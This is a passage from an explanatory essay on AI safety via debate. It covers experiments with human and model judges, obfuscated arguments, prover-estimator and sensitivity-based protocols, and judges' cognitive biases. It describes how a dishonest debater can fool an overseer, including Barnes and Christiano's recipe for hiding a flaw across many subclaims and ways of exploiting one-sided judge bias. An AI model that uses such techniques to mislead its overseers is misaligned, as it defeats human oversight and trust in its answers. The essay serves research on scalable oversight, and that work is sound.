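Inferential distance most directly threatens the assumption about simple, flawed ideas. One of Hobbhahn's examples is the belief that tariffs benefit a country's economy, which takes one sentence to state but, he says, some knowledge of economics to recognize as wrong. He added that choosing clever judges may not be enough, since even the cleverest people probably hold many beliefs that seem obvious but are wrong.

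Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, replied in the comments, and Hobbhahn revised the post twice as a result. Shah first argued that the person from 1800 only has to find the claim that electricity exists more plausible than its denial, after an equally able opponent has tried to discredit it. They can do this without understanding electricity. The opponent also has to choose which part of the story to attack, and can't switch to another after losing on it.

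Shah also argued that a simple falsehood gives the other side something to attack. Hobbhahn had asked what would happen if accepted physics were fundamentally wrong and both debaters knew it. The dishonest debater could sound sensible by defending the textbook theory, while the honest one would have to teach a new theory. Shah answered that the honest debater could first point out flaws and inconsistencies in the textbook theory, then introduce the new one gradually. He conceded that a short debate on this question would reward deception.

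Hobbhahn withdrew most of his criticisms. He dropped his worries about the judge's motives, for example, because a developer's own safety researchers would have good reasons to judge carefully. He and Shah agreed that debate's success depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Hobbhahn remained less confident than Shah that even careful judges would always reach the most rational answer.

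Shah's point about refutation works well for the wall. The honest debater can ask the couple to knock on another wall that they know holds up the stairs. It sounds hollow too, so the honest debater has refuted the argument from hollowness in one statement, without having to explain joists. But the couple still don't know whether their own wall holds anything up. If the dishonest debater is then allowed to say that the neighbours removed the same wall last year, the honest debater has to start again. Pointing out flaws is therefore enough only if the judge counts a refuted argument as a loss, or if the dishonest debater runs out of simple false arguments before the debate ends. Shah's rule against switching arguments deals with this if the judge can tell when a debater has switched.

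### Experiments where the judge lacks a text

Many early experiments with human judges used reading comprehension, where the judge's main disadvantage is missing information. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations. The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds with each story. They saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments.

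Quotations helped the judges, but adding arguments did not improve their accuracy further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that hurried readers had often chosen and careful readers had often rated the most tempting. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers who replied said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

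The writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments. The judges were the best 16 of 32 from a pilot, and they had five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments as well. The differences were too small to rule out chance.

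Parrish and colleagues also changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Among judges who had read both rounds of argument, abstentions rose from 7.1% to 22.0%, wrong verdicts fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, and correct verdicts fell from 72.2% to 64.7%. Judges without arguments made almost exactly as many errors under this scoring, so the arguments still weren't helping. But the change is relevant to the fourth premise, because judges chose fewer false answers when they had good reason to abstain.

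*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) widened the knowledge gap between debaters and judges by hiding the story from the judge completely. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's undergraduate debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters per turn from stories that averaged 27,700 characters. Judges could question the debaters, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

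This is consistent with the earlier results. The judges in the 2022 experiments could skim the story and already had well-chosen quotations, so the arguments added little. In the 2023 experiment, everything the judge knew about the story came from the debaters. Debate also had an easier baseline to beat, because the consultants it was compared with had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

The mistakes in the 2023 debates are more informative about explanations that run out of time. The judge's score was

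log₂(p) − 0.05t

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Another round was therefore cheap. For a judge at 80%, it paid for itself if it raised that probability to 83%. Even so, in a third of the mistakes the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, which left the debaters no chance to reply to the judge's final reasoning. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. So a debate can end too early even when there is no strict limit, and even when the truth is only a quotation away.

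When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that the model may not yet have been skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for an opponent to matter.

These judges didn't know what happened in the story, but they had the concepts to understand it once somebody showed them the passage.

### Experiments where the judge sees everything

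In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Debate helped less reliably in a study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues from the same year when the judge saw the same problem as the debaters and so wasn't missing information. Judges in the hidden-text experiments may therefore have seemed to reason better partly because the debaters gave them evidence they lacked.

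Elasky and colleagues tried to find out what determines whether debate helps. In their debates, a proposer writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model acts as the judge. It sees the task, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. They scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

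| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

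The two smallest values are indistinguishable from zero, and the 14-point gain on code shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. Surprisingly, debate helped the judge in the Gemini row a great deal, even though that judge could solve only one puzzle in eight. A judge can evidently use a debate about a problem even when it is much worse than the debaters at solving it.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 78% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, whatever the format. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's remarks as if they were testimony. Qwen3-4B also checked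 less with a critic. The study had only five pairings, and the two unsuccessful ones met neither condition, so Elasky and colleagues can't say how much each condition matters on its own. They present their explanation as a hypothesis.

Inferential distance may help explain the successes. Writing a program or finding the rule behind a puzzle may take many steps, but an objection can be short. A critic can name one input on which the program fails, or one grid that the proposed rule gets wrong, and the judge can check that example without knowing how to solve the problem. This also fits the finding that rebuttals made no difference. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

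The question is then how often a false answer has a flaw that a critic can show in one step. Programs and puzzles are favourable cases because a single counterexample proves an answer wrong. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could do something similar for scientific proposals by pointing out a hidden causal assumption or a confounding factor, but they didn't test this. A judge would also need to know some experimental design to see why a confounding factor matters.

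Other evidence also suggests that a larger capability gap makes oversight harder. In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied oversight as a game between models and rated the models by how often they won, as chess players are rated. According to Elasky and colleagues, overseers succeeded less often in the debate game as the system they oversaw grew stronger. We can't tell from a single rating whether the losing overseers lacked facts, concepts or skill.

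None of these experiments isolated inferential distance. That would require giving judges of equal ability the same texts and varying only how many unfamiliar ideas the true answer depends on. The 2026 study by Carro, Mester and colleagues on unfamiliar scientific topics came closest. The gain among its human judges suggests that people can learn some of the ideas they need in one debate, though they were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

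### Knowing which fact to check

A judge who can check facts still has to know which ones matter. In a small experiment from 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, debated 106 questions about three invented continents. The debaters could read a page-long description of each continent, but the judge couldn't. The judge could submit a few factual claims to another copy of the model, which looked them up and reported whether the description supported, contradicted or didn't address each one.

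With no checks, a judge the same size as the debaters sided with the dishonest one in 1.9% of debates. This rose to 8.8% with one check and 9.4% with two, then fell to 5.3% with five. In a smaller set of 39 debates with twenty checks, the judge made no mistakes. A much smaller judge sided with the dishonest debater in 18.6% of debates with no checks and 26.1% with two.

Two kinds of error caused the damage. Sometimes the judge checked a claim by the honest debater that was true in substance but slightly overstated, and the model that looked it up answered "no". For example, the debater claimed that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute", when the text recorded the payment but did not mention whether there was a dispute. At other times, the judge confirmed that something irrelevant the dishonest debater had said was true, and so trusted that debater more. The smaller judge mostly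 made the second error.

The very low starting figure needs some caution because no judge in the experiment saw the two answers without a debate, so the correct answers may have looked more convincing from the start. A better look-up model would also have prevented some of the errors. But mistaking a true statement for a relevant one is hard to fix by adding facts, because seeing what a fact is relevant to is one of the steps the judge is missing. For example, a couple who confirm that their wall is hollow have checked a true statement but moved further from the right answer.

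### Following only the last step

The main reply is that the judge never needs to follow the whole explanation. In a *recursive debate*, such as the one about prime numbers, the dispute narrows to one small subclaim. The honest debater says that the wall holds up the floor because the joists end on it, joists need support at their ends, and a hollow wall can provide that support. The dishonest debater has to reject one of these claims. If he denies that the joists end on the wall, the couple lift a floorboard and look. They settle the debate correctly, even if they never learn how a hollow wall can carry a floor.

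The same method could help the time traveller. A dispute about whether electricity exists might narrow to whether rubbed amber picks up scraps of paper, which a person in 1800 could test at the table. Subclaims that the opponent did not attack count as granted, on the assumption that an equally able opponent would have attacked the weakest one.

This works only if the question splits into parts that the judge can check. The judge also has to see that the parts together establish the claim. Otherwise a debater could win every small dispute and still draw the wrong conclusion. Finally, the judge has to understand the words, though a partial understanding is sometimes enough. The couple need to know only that a joist is a long timber under the floorboards. Similarly, a judge might accept that a mathematical object has a certain property, and use that property, without being able to define the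 object.

Some concepts are harder to do without. Suppose an inventor shows a judge a box and claims it produces electricity forever without fuel. The honest debater knows that this is impossible because energy is conserved. Without the concept of energy, the judge has no reason to think that a fact about one machine applies to another, and would have to consider every possible machine separately. The honest debater could split the law of conservation of energy into smaller claims, such as that many experiments have tested it and that physicists overwhelmingly accept it. These claims are easier to check, but the judge would then be relying partly on the physicists. The judge can't rely on experts in this way if the debaters are AI systems that have discovered something no human authority yet accepts.

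A developer can also try to reduce the number of steps each debate has to explain by choosing a judge that already understands more of the argument. This could be a model only slightly weaker than the debaters, which people have already checked with the help of a still weaker model. However, a mistake at one level can pass to the next, because a judge that accepted a false answer in one debate helps decide what counts as obvious in the following one.

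Recursion also depends on the honest debater being able to say which part of a false argument is wrong. This is easy in the wall example, because the lie is about where a piece of timber ends. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows which part is wrong, so the honest one can't point the judge to it.

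## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In a recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob picks one he thinks is false. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one the judge can check, and whoever is right about it wins the debate. This works when Bob can tell which subclaim is false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Alice has written a large change to a program, and Bob says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it line by line. Bob points to a line that uses a library (ready-made code from elsewhere) and says the library doesn't do what Alice thinks. She quotes its documentation, and he replies that the company runs a different version. The judge looks up the version and settles the debate without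 reading the program.

Bob could do this because he had found the bug. If he had known only that the program was bound to fail somewhere, he would have had to guess which function to attack.

### The problem in debates between people

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics problems. To find judges who were careful but knew less than the debaters, they accepted only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

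Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters made a vague statement and later gave it whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. Debaters could also gain by exaggerating. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and a debater puts it at 99.99%, the exaggerated figure looks better than the honest one 98% of the time. So the researchers stopped counting wins and scored the stated probabilities instead.

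A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters knew that the conclusion was false but neither knew which step was wrong. Researchers found no fix for this problem.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it has none, apart from one and itself. Every number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to discuss that range. She picks a number *X* somewhere inside it and makes two claims:

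- There is no factor below *X*.
- There is no factor from *X* up to the square root.

Bob can prove that one of these is false, but he can't say which. If he always could, he could find the factor in about a thousand choices, which would solve a problem whose difficulty protects encrypted messages. In the debate about how many primes are below 16, by contrast, Bob could count the primes himself.

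Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to fool anyone. Bob can explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so Alice's failure to find one means little. Physics worried Barnes and Christiano more, because they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and these arguments looked like honest ones. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so we don't know how well hidden the flaws were.

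### A recipe for hiding a flaw

They also give a general recipe, which a hidden coin can illustrate. Alice wants to defend the claim that a museum is open today, although both debaters know that it is closed. A coin lies under a cup, and nobody has looked at it. Alice claims:

- The coin shows heads.
- Either the coin shows tails or the museum is open.

If both claims are true, the museum must be open. But exactly one is false, and the coin determines which. Alice can use more hidden coins to split each claim in two, giving four claims, one of which is false. After seven rounds of splitting, she has 128 claims, each equally likely to be the false one.

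Any judge would see that a coin has nothing to do with a museum, so in a real debate Alice needs subclaims that sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After many such choices, Alice is either defending something true or relying on several substantial falsehoods that nobody has caught.

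### A hundred steps and one mistake

Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts with ten steps each, and one of the hundred steps is wrong. Bob picks a part at random and then a step at random. He finds the mistake 1 time in 100, so Alice wins the other 99 debates with a false answer. Bob would need 459 debates to have a 99% chance of catching her at least once. Reading all hundred steps would be less work for the judge.

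Bob can also try telling the judge how unsure he is. He honestly thinks that each step is 99% likely to be right. If mistakes were independent of each other, the whole argument would have a chance of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of being right. But these mistakes aren't independent. Exactly one step is wrong, so the argument has no chance of being right. If instead all hundred steps rested on one shared assumption, with a 1% chance of being false, the argument would be 99% likely to be right. The same hundred estimates are therefore compatible with almost any level of confidence in the conclusion.

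Barnes and Christiano dealt with part of this by having debaters state how likely each claim is if the earlier ones are true. Bob would then say 99/100 for the first step, 98/99 for the second and so on, down to zero for the last. These figures multiply to zero, which is correct. But the judge still has to decide whether to believe Bob's figures or Alice's.

### Why the judge can't just reject long arguments

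Now suppose all hundred steps of Alice's argument are correct, but a dishonest Bob says that one of them is wrong and that he can't tell which. The judge again sees a long argument, one debater who defends it and another who disputes it.

Checking a few steps hardly helps, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct, as is every step in the honest one. A judge who starts with no preference and finds ten different steps correct should be only 53% confident that the argument is honest. Finding fifty correct raises this to 67%, and the judge would have to find 95 of the hundred steps correct to reach 95%.

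A judge can guard against obfuscated arguments by rejecting every long one, but Bob can then defeat any truth that needs a long argument by saying it must contain a mistake somewhere. Some truths in the physics debates did need long arguments. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments that had each reached about thirty steps with less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

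Honest arguments get this long partly because of inferential distance. A physicist may recognise the answer from having solved many similar problems, but a layperson can't check that experience. The physicist then has to construct a step-by-step argument that doesn't follow their own thinking, and they might not notice a mistake in it even though they know its conclusion is true.

The judge can trust a long argument if the opponent would probably have found any mistake in it, as with a well-understood proof. But the honest debater has to convince the judge of this, and mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. The judge can also trust a long argument whose conclusion would survive a few mistakes, because the conclusion would be false only if the argument had many flaws, and a random search would probably find one of them.

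Barnes and Christiano concluded that the original hopes for debate had been too optimistic. A fast judge could settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters had unlimited computing power. But when the debaters have to work fast too, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, meaning those with a complete written proof short enough for a fast judge to check using random numbers. Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol, works within this limit and has the debaters write out the whole argument.

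Later work from UK AISI describes arguments whose flaw nobody can find as the main way a debate could fail to reach the answer that a full examination would give. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls avoiding them an area of active research.

### Paying Bob for honest doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way around the problem in 2025, in the first version of the paper that gives the software example. In their *prover-estimator debate*, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true.

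1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. Together, these imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split.
4. If Bob's new figure differs from his old one in the direction Alice predicted, Bob pays her in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
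5. Alice picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. When they reach a subclaim small enough to check, the judge decides whether it is true. The verdict replaces Bob's new figure in the last payment.

Each payment to Alice is, on average,

weight × direction × (new figure − old figure)

where the direction is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight grows every round, so that an early lie costs Bob more when it comes out than he earned from it. Alice also receives a small opening payment, which is larger the more probable Bob thinks her answer is.

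For the argument with one mistake in a hundred steps, Bob says the conclusion is certainly false. He explains that exactly one of the ten parts is wrong and gives each a 90% chance of being correct. When Alice picks a part, he gives each of its steps a 99% chance. These estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice earns nothing from the early rounds. In the last round she says 99% is too low. In 99 debates out of 100, the judge finds the step correct and she gains 0.01. In the remaining one she loses 0.99, so her average gain is zero. In the simpler recursive debate, she would have won 99 times out of 100 with the same argument.

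### What the theorem guarantees

In both parts of the theorem, *d* is the number of times Alice splits a claim, and *ρ* is a limit on how sensitive the argument may be to small errors.

- An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument stays within the limit, receives at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, however capable Bob is.
- For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average payment to at most *c*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) plus a small error, where *c* is the share of questions that she answers correctly.

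Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The second part protects the judge from obfuscated arguments because it holds even if nobody can answer the subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that Alice splits each claim into only a few subclaims when they describe the computing power Bob needs for this protection as comparable to hers. With *q* subclaims per split, the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice, and training would have to find the strategy another way. Because Bob's best reply depends on what Alice does, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

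The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. An earlier preprint also defined sensitivity in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who joined as authors found and corrected the error.

### What the stability condition excludes

The *stability condition* limits how sensitive the conclusion can be to errors in the subclaims. A split is *ρ*-stable if, for any small probability *ε*, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. If an argument needs all ten of its parts, a 10% chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certainly false, so *ρ* has to be at least 10.

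The protocol needs the condition because Bob could otherwise pay less by lying than by telling the truth. Suppose that all hundred of Alice's steps are correct but the designer has set *ρ* to 4. The opening payment has a weight of 1/64, and the three rounds have weights of 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Bob is honest, he agrees with every step and pays Alice 1/64, or about 0.016. But he can also lie by repeating the estimates from the last example, as if one step were wrong. Alice then gets no opening payment and nothing from the first two rounds. In the last round, the judge confirms a step that Bob put at 99%, so he pays her only 0.01.

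Prover-estimator debate therefore rejects delicate arguments, whether they are true or false. This keeps obfuscated arguments from winning, but it doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's problem of telling them apart from honest arguments that are just as long and fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. They also point out that Alice needs only one stable argument, and that training would reward her for finding it. For example, an engineer arguing that a bridge is safe could rely on several independent load tests instead of one long calculation, but she would lose if she had only the calculation.

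### Measuring how fragile an argument is

In October 2026, four of the same researchers published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They had noticed that the stability limit equals *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity computer scientists already knew.

Suppose Alice claims that most of nine studies find a drug effective, and says that six of them do. Her conclusion is false only if she is wrong about at least two of those six. Her answers about any two of them form a *block*, a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them changed. Each block gets a weight, and the weights of the blocks containing any one study can add up to at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest possible total weight of all the blocks. Here it is 3, because the six studies can form three separate pairs with a weight of 1 each. No other choice of weights gives a higher total,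 since every block includes at least two of the six studies. The weights can also be fractions, which are needed to reach the maximum if Alice says that seven studies support her.

Bob can use the same calculation to choose what to check. He picks one of the six studies at random, and if the conclusion is false, he has at least a one in three chance of picking a study that Alice misreported.

| What Alice claims about nine studies | Fewest that must be wrong | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a wrong one, at least |
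|---|---|---|---|
| 5 support her, and she needs a majority | 1 | 5 | 1/5 |
| 6 support her, and she needs a majority | 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 7 support her, and she needs a majority | 3 | 7/3 | 3/7 |
| 9 support her, and she needs a majority | 5 | 9/5 | 5/9 |
| 9 support her, and she needs all nine | 1 | 9 | 1/9 |

In each round of the new protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob then calculates the sensitivity. If it is above the limit *ρ*, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from that calculation, and the next round starts from that subclaim. This repeats until they reach a subclaim the judge can check.

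Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, without knowing which of them are false. This makes his job much easier than in the original game, where he had to identify the flaw, and easier than in prover-estimator debate, where his estimates must be good enough that Alice can't exploit them. His best strategy also no longer depends on Alice's, which should make training more stable.

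### How many debates it takes

If Alice's answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of choosing a false subclaim in each round. After *d* rounds, his chance of winning is at least

1/*ρ*^*d*

and the debaters can repeat the debate until he is very likely to have caught her. Suppose Alice's argument has three levels, each claim depends on a majority of 99 subclaims, and the sensitivity is at most 4 every time. The complete argument has 970,299 final steps. Bob's chance in one debate is at least 1 in 64, so 293 debates give him a 99% chance of catching a false answer.

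Splitting the argument doesn't help Bob when it has a hundred steps that must all be correct. Ten parts of ten steps give a sensitivity of 10 at both levels, so his chance is again 1 in 100. His chance is also small when an argument has many levels, even if it is stable. With a sensitivity of 4 and ten levels, it is about one in a million.

The minimum number of verdicts that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves applies to arguments whose sensitivity is at least *ρ* at every split. Imagine that an honest Bob and the judge work together, see Alice's whole argument, question her as much as they like and choose each check in the light of earlier ones. To reach the right conclusion with probability 1 − *e*, whether the argument is true or false, they still need at least

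(1 − 2*e*) × *ρ*^*d*

verdicts on final steps. To be right 90% of the time about the argument with a hundred necessary steps, they would have to check at least 80 of them. For an argument with three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at each split, the minimum is 52 verdicts. The protocol itself needs more checks than this, but only by a constant factor and the extra repetitions that make an error very unlikely.

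This lower bound treats the judge as a *black box*, meaning that Bob can ask for a verdict on any step but can't work out the verdict from knowing how the judge thinks. It also assumes the final steps are all different, so one verdict can't settle several of them. Elsewhere in computer science, researchers have found much stronger protocols by using the box's inner workings, which here would be like reading the program that produces the judge's verdicts. The paper considers this implausible for human judgement but leaves open whether a weaker assumption about the judge could help.

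### What the experiments have tested

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their 2023 debates about hidden stories. This is encouraging, but their questions left little room for such arguments, because the honest debater could refute a false claim by quoting the story. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. That is a different problem, because an opponent with the story could have found the evidence.

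In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, played the prover and the estimator on questions about long passages. Stronger models acted as the judge by voting on the final subclaims. In each training round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to these verdicts. Every fifth round, they also updated the prover, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

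Neither model clearly improved in up to 100 rounds. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate after training, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%, although it was given the passage.

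Guan and Hou conclude that rules which reward honesty in theory may not teach it in practice. They argue that model size doesn't fully explain this, but their experiment can't establish that. They list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among its limitations, and the prover hardly changed from the model they started with, so it didn't learn to obfuscate either. They also didn't measure obfuscation or plant hidden flaws in any arguments. Their result shows how hard the protocol is to train, but not whether it would stop an obfuscated argument.

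### What would show that real questions have stable arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions fall into two groups. Some, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct, depend on every step, and a computer could check those in a formal language. Others, such as many questions in empirical science, depend on a lot of uncertain evidence, and debate could handle those. But many questions belong to both groups. For example, a claim about a drug may need only a majority of trials to be sound, while each trial is sound only if the researchers assigned patients at random, measured the right outcome and analysed the data correctly. If the sensitivity is 4 for the trials and 3 for the conditions on each trial, Bob's chance of finding a flaw falls to 1 in 12.

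Neither paper measures how often real questions have stable arguments. Researchers could find out by taking questions that experts have already settled, in the fields where they want to use debate. The experts would write arguments that a layperson can check, and the researchers would calculate the sensitivity of every split. The results would support debate if most questions had an argument with low sensitivity and few levels, and if the experts could answer every subclaim in it. Other experts would have to confirm that the subclaims establish the conclusion, because labeling a split a majority vote doesn't show that a majority of its subclaims is enough to establish the claim. The researchers would also have to count every question for which the experts could produce only a fragile argument.

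A second experiment could show whether judges can ever trust fragile arguments. Researchers would plant one mistake in a correct argument and record how often a capable opponent finds it as the argument gets longer. If opponents nearly always found it, then when they found no mistake in another argument of the same kind, that would be good evidence that there wasn't one. Barnes and Christiano expected the first kind of evidence to fall short. They believed that many important decisions have no justification short or robust enough for a judge to verify by debate.

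## When a false answer fits what the judge already believes

Debates can fail because nobody can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. They can also fail when the honest debater finds the flaw at once and explains it in a sentence, if the judge understands the explanation but doesn't believe it. For example, a patient with a cold may understand one adviser's explanation that antibiotics don't work against viruses, but still side with the other, who recommends them, because they seemed to work last winter.

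Such errors are more dangerous than random ones. In its safety case sketch, UK AISI expects judges' random errors to cancel out over training, which leaves systematic errors as the concern, such as when a claim plays on human biases or emotions. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the judge as a function that assigns a probability to each possible answer. A procedure that can only question this judge can overcome random errors by asking often enough. If each of 101 judges independently has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, so asking more judges makes the result worse.

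### Biases that help a debater and biases that help an answer

A judge who prefers long speeches, technical words or the first speaker has a *symmetric bias*, because either debater can benefit from it. A *one-sided bias* favours one of the answers, whoever defends it. The judge may already believe that answer, or want it to be true out of loyalty to a family, party or team.

Suppose a football supporter has to decide whether a defender on her team committed a foul. Quotations from the rule book impress her, and she would like the answer to be no. If the debater arguing "no foul" stops quoting the rules and the debater arguing "foul" starts, the quotations will help the case for "foul" instead, but her loyalty will still favor "no foul".

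Honesty can remain the best strategy when a judge has a symmetric bias, meaning one that both debaters can exploit equally. Suppose the true answer would win 55% of debates with plain speeches, and using jargon raises a debater's win rate by nine percentage points if the opponent doesn't use it. Each debater gains by using jargon whatever the other does, so both will use it. If the effects cancel, the true answer wins 55% of debates again. The speeches are harder to read, and the verdicts are noisier if one debater is better at jargon, but the honest debater still wins more often over many debates. If only the dishonest debater uses jargon, however, the true answer wins 46% of the time. This might happen with logical fallacies, since a debater with a sound argument has less use for them.

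When a judge's bias is one-sided, a debater can do best by giving the false answer, even if both debaters argue in the same way. If the supporter's loyalty is strong enough, "no foul" wins whether or not there was a foul, so a debater asked about a real foul will do best by denying it. The supporter will still be right about every fair tackle, so her average accuracy may look respectable.

### How long a false belief can hold out

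Suppose the patient starts at 9 to 1 against the true answer, which gives it a 10% chance. The honest debater has the better of every round, so each round multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 1.5. After *n* rounds, the patient's belief in the truth is

1.5ⁿ / (9 + 1.5ⁿ)

| Rounds | Belief in the truth, starting at 9 to 1 against | Belief in the truth, starting with no opinion |
|---|---|---|
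| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 14% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 69% |
| 3 | 27% | 77% |
| 4 | 36% | 84% |
| 5 | 46% | 88% |
| 6 | 56% | 92% |

If the debate ends after four rounds, the patient thinks the true answer is only 36% likely, so the false answer wins even though the honest debater argued better in every round. The patient doesn't put the true answer above 50% until the sixth round. A judge who started with no opinion would have sided with it after the first.

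Each round adds the same amount to the log-odds, as independent evidence did in the model of debate, so a much stronger belief doesn't take proportionally more rounds to overcome. A patient who starts at 99 to 1 against the truth needs 12 rounds. If judges weigh the arguments fairly, enough rounds will correct any false belief short of complete certainty.

But a belief can also change how much weight a judge gives each argument. Suppose that in each round, the honest debater's argument would triple the odds for the truth and the dishonest debater's would halve them, which gives the factor of 1.5. If the patient counts arguments that fit their belief twice, the dishonest argument cuts the odds to a quarter, and the factor falls to 3 × ¼ = 0.75. After four rounds, the patient's belief in the truth has fallen from 10% to about 3%, and a longer debate would push it lower.

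So a false belief may delay the truth or block it completely, depending on whether that factor is above or below 1 for real judges.

### Detective stories with a manipulated side

That number can't be worked out by arithmetic. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) called for tests of how people judge adversarial arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) built on that call with an experiment on symmetric biases. It left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, because that bias is hard to induce with text alone.

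The experiment used four short detective puzzles with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the puzzle had most often thought guilty. Each debater gave three speeches: an account of the facts that suited its side, an accusation, and a rebuttal. Both could interpret the evidence freely but could not invent any. The judges hadn't read the puzzles.

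The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- Anchoring changed where facts from the opening account appeared, so that an early impression would carry more weight.
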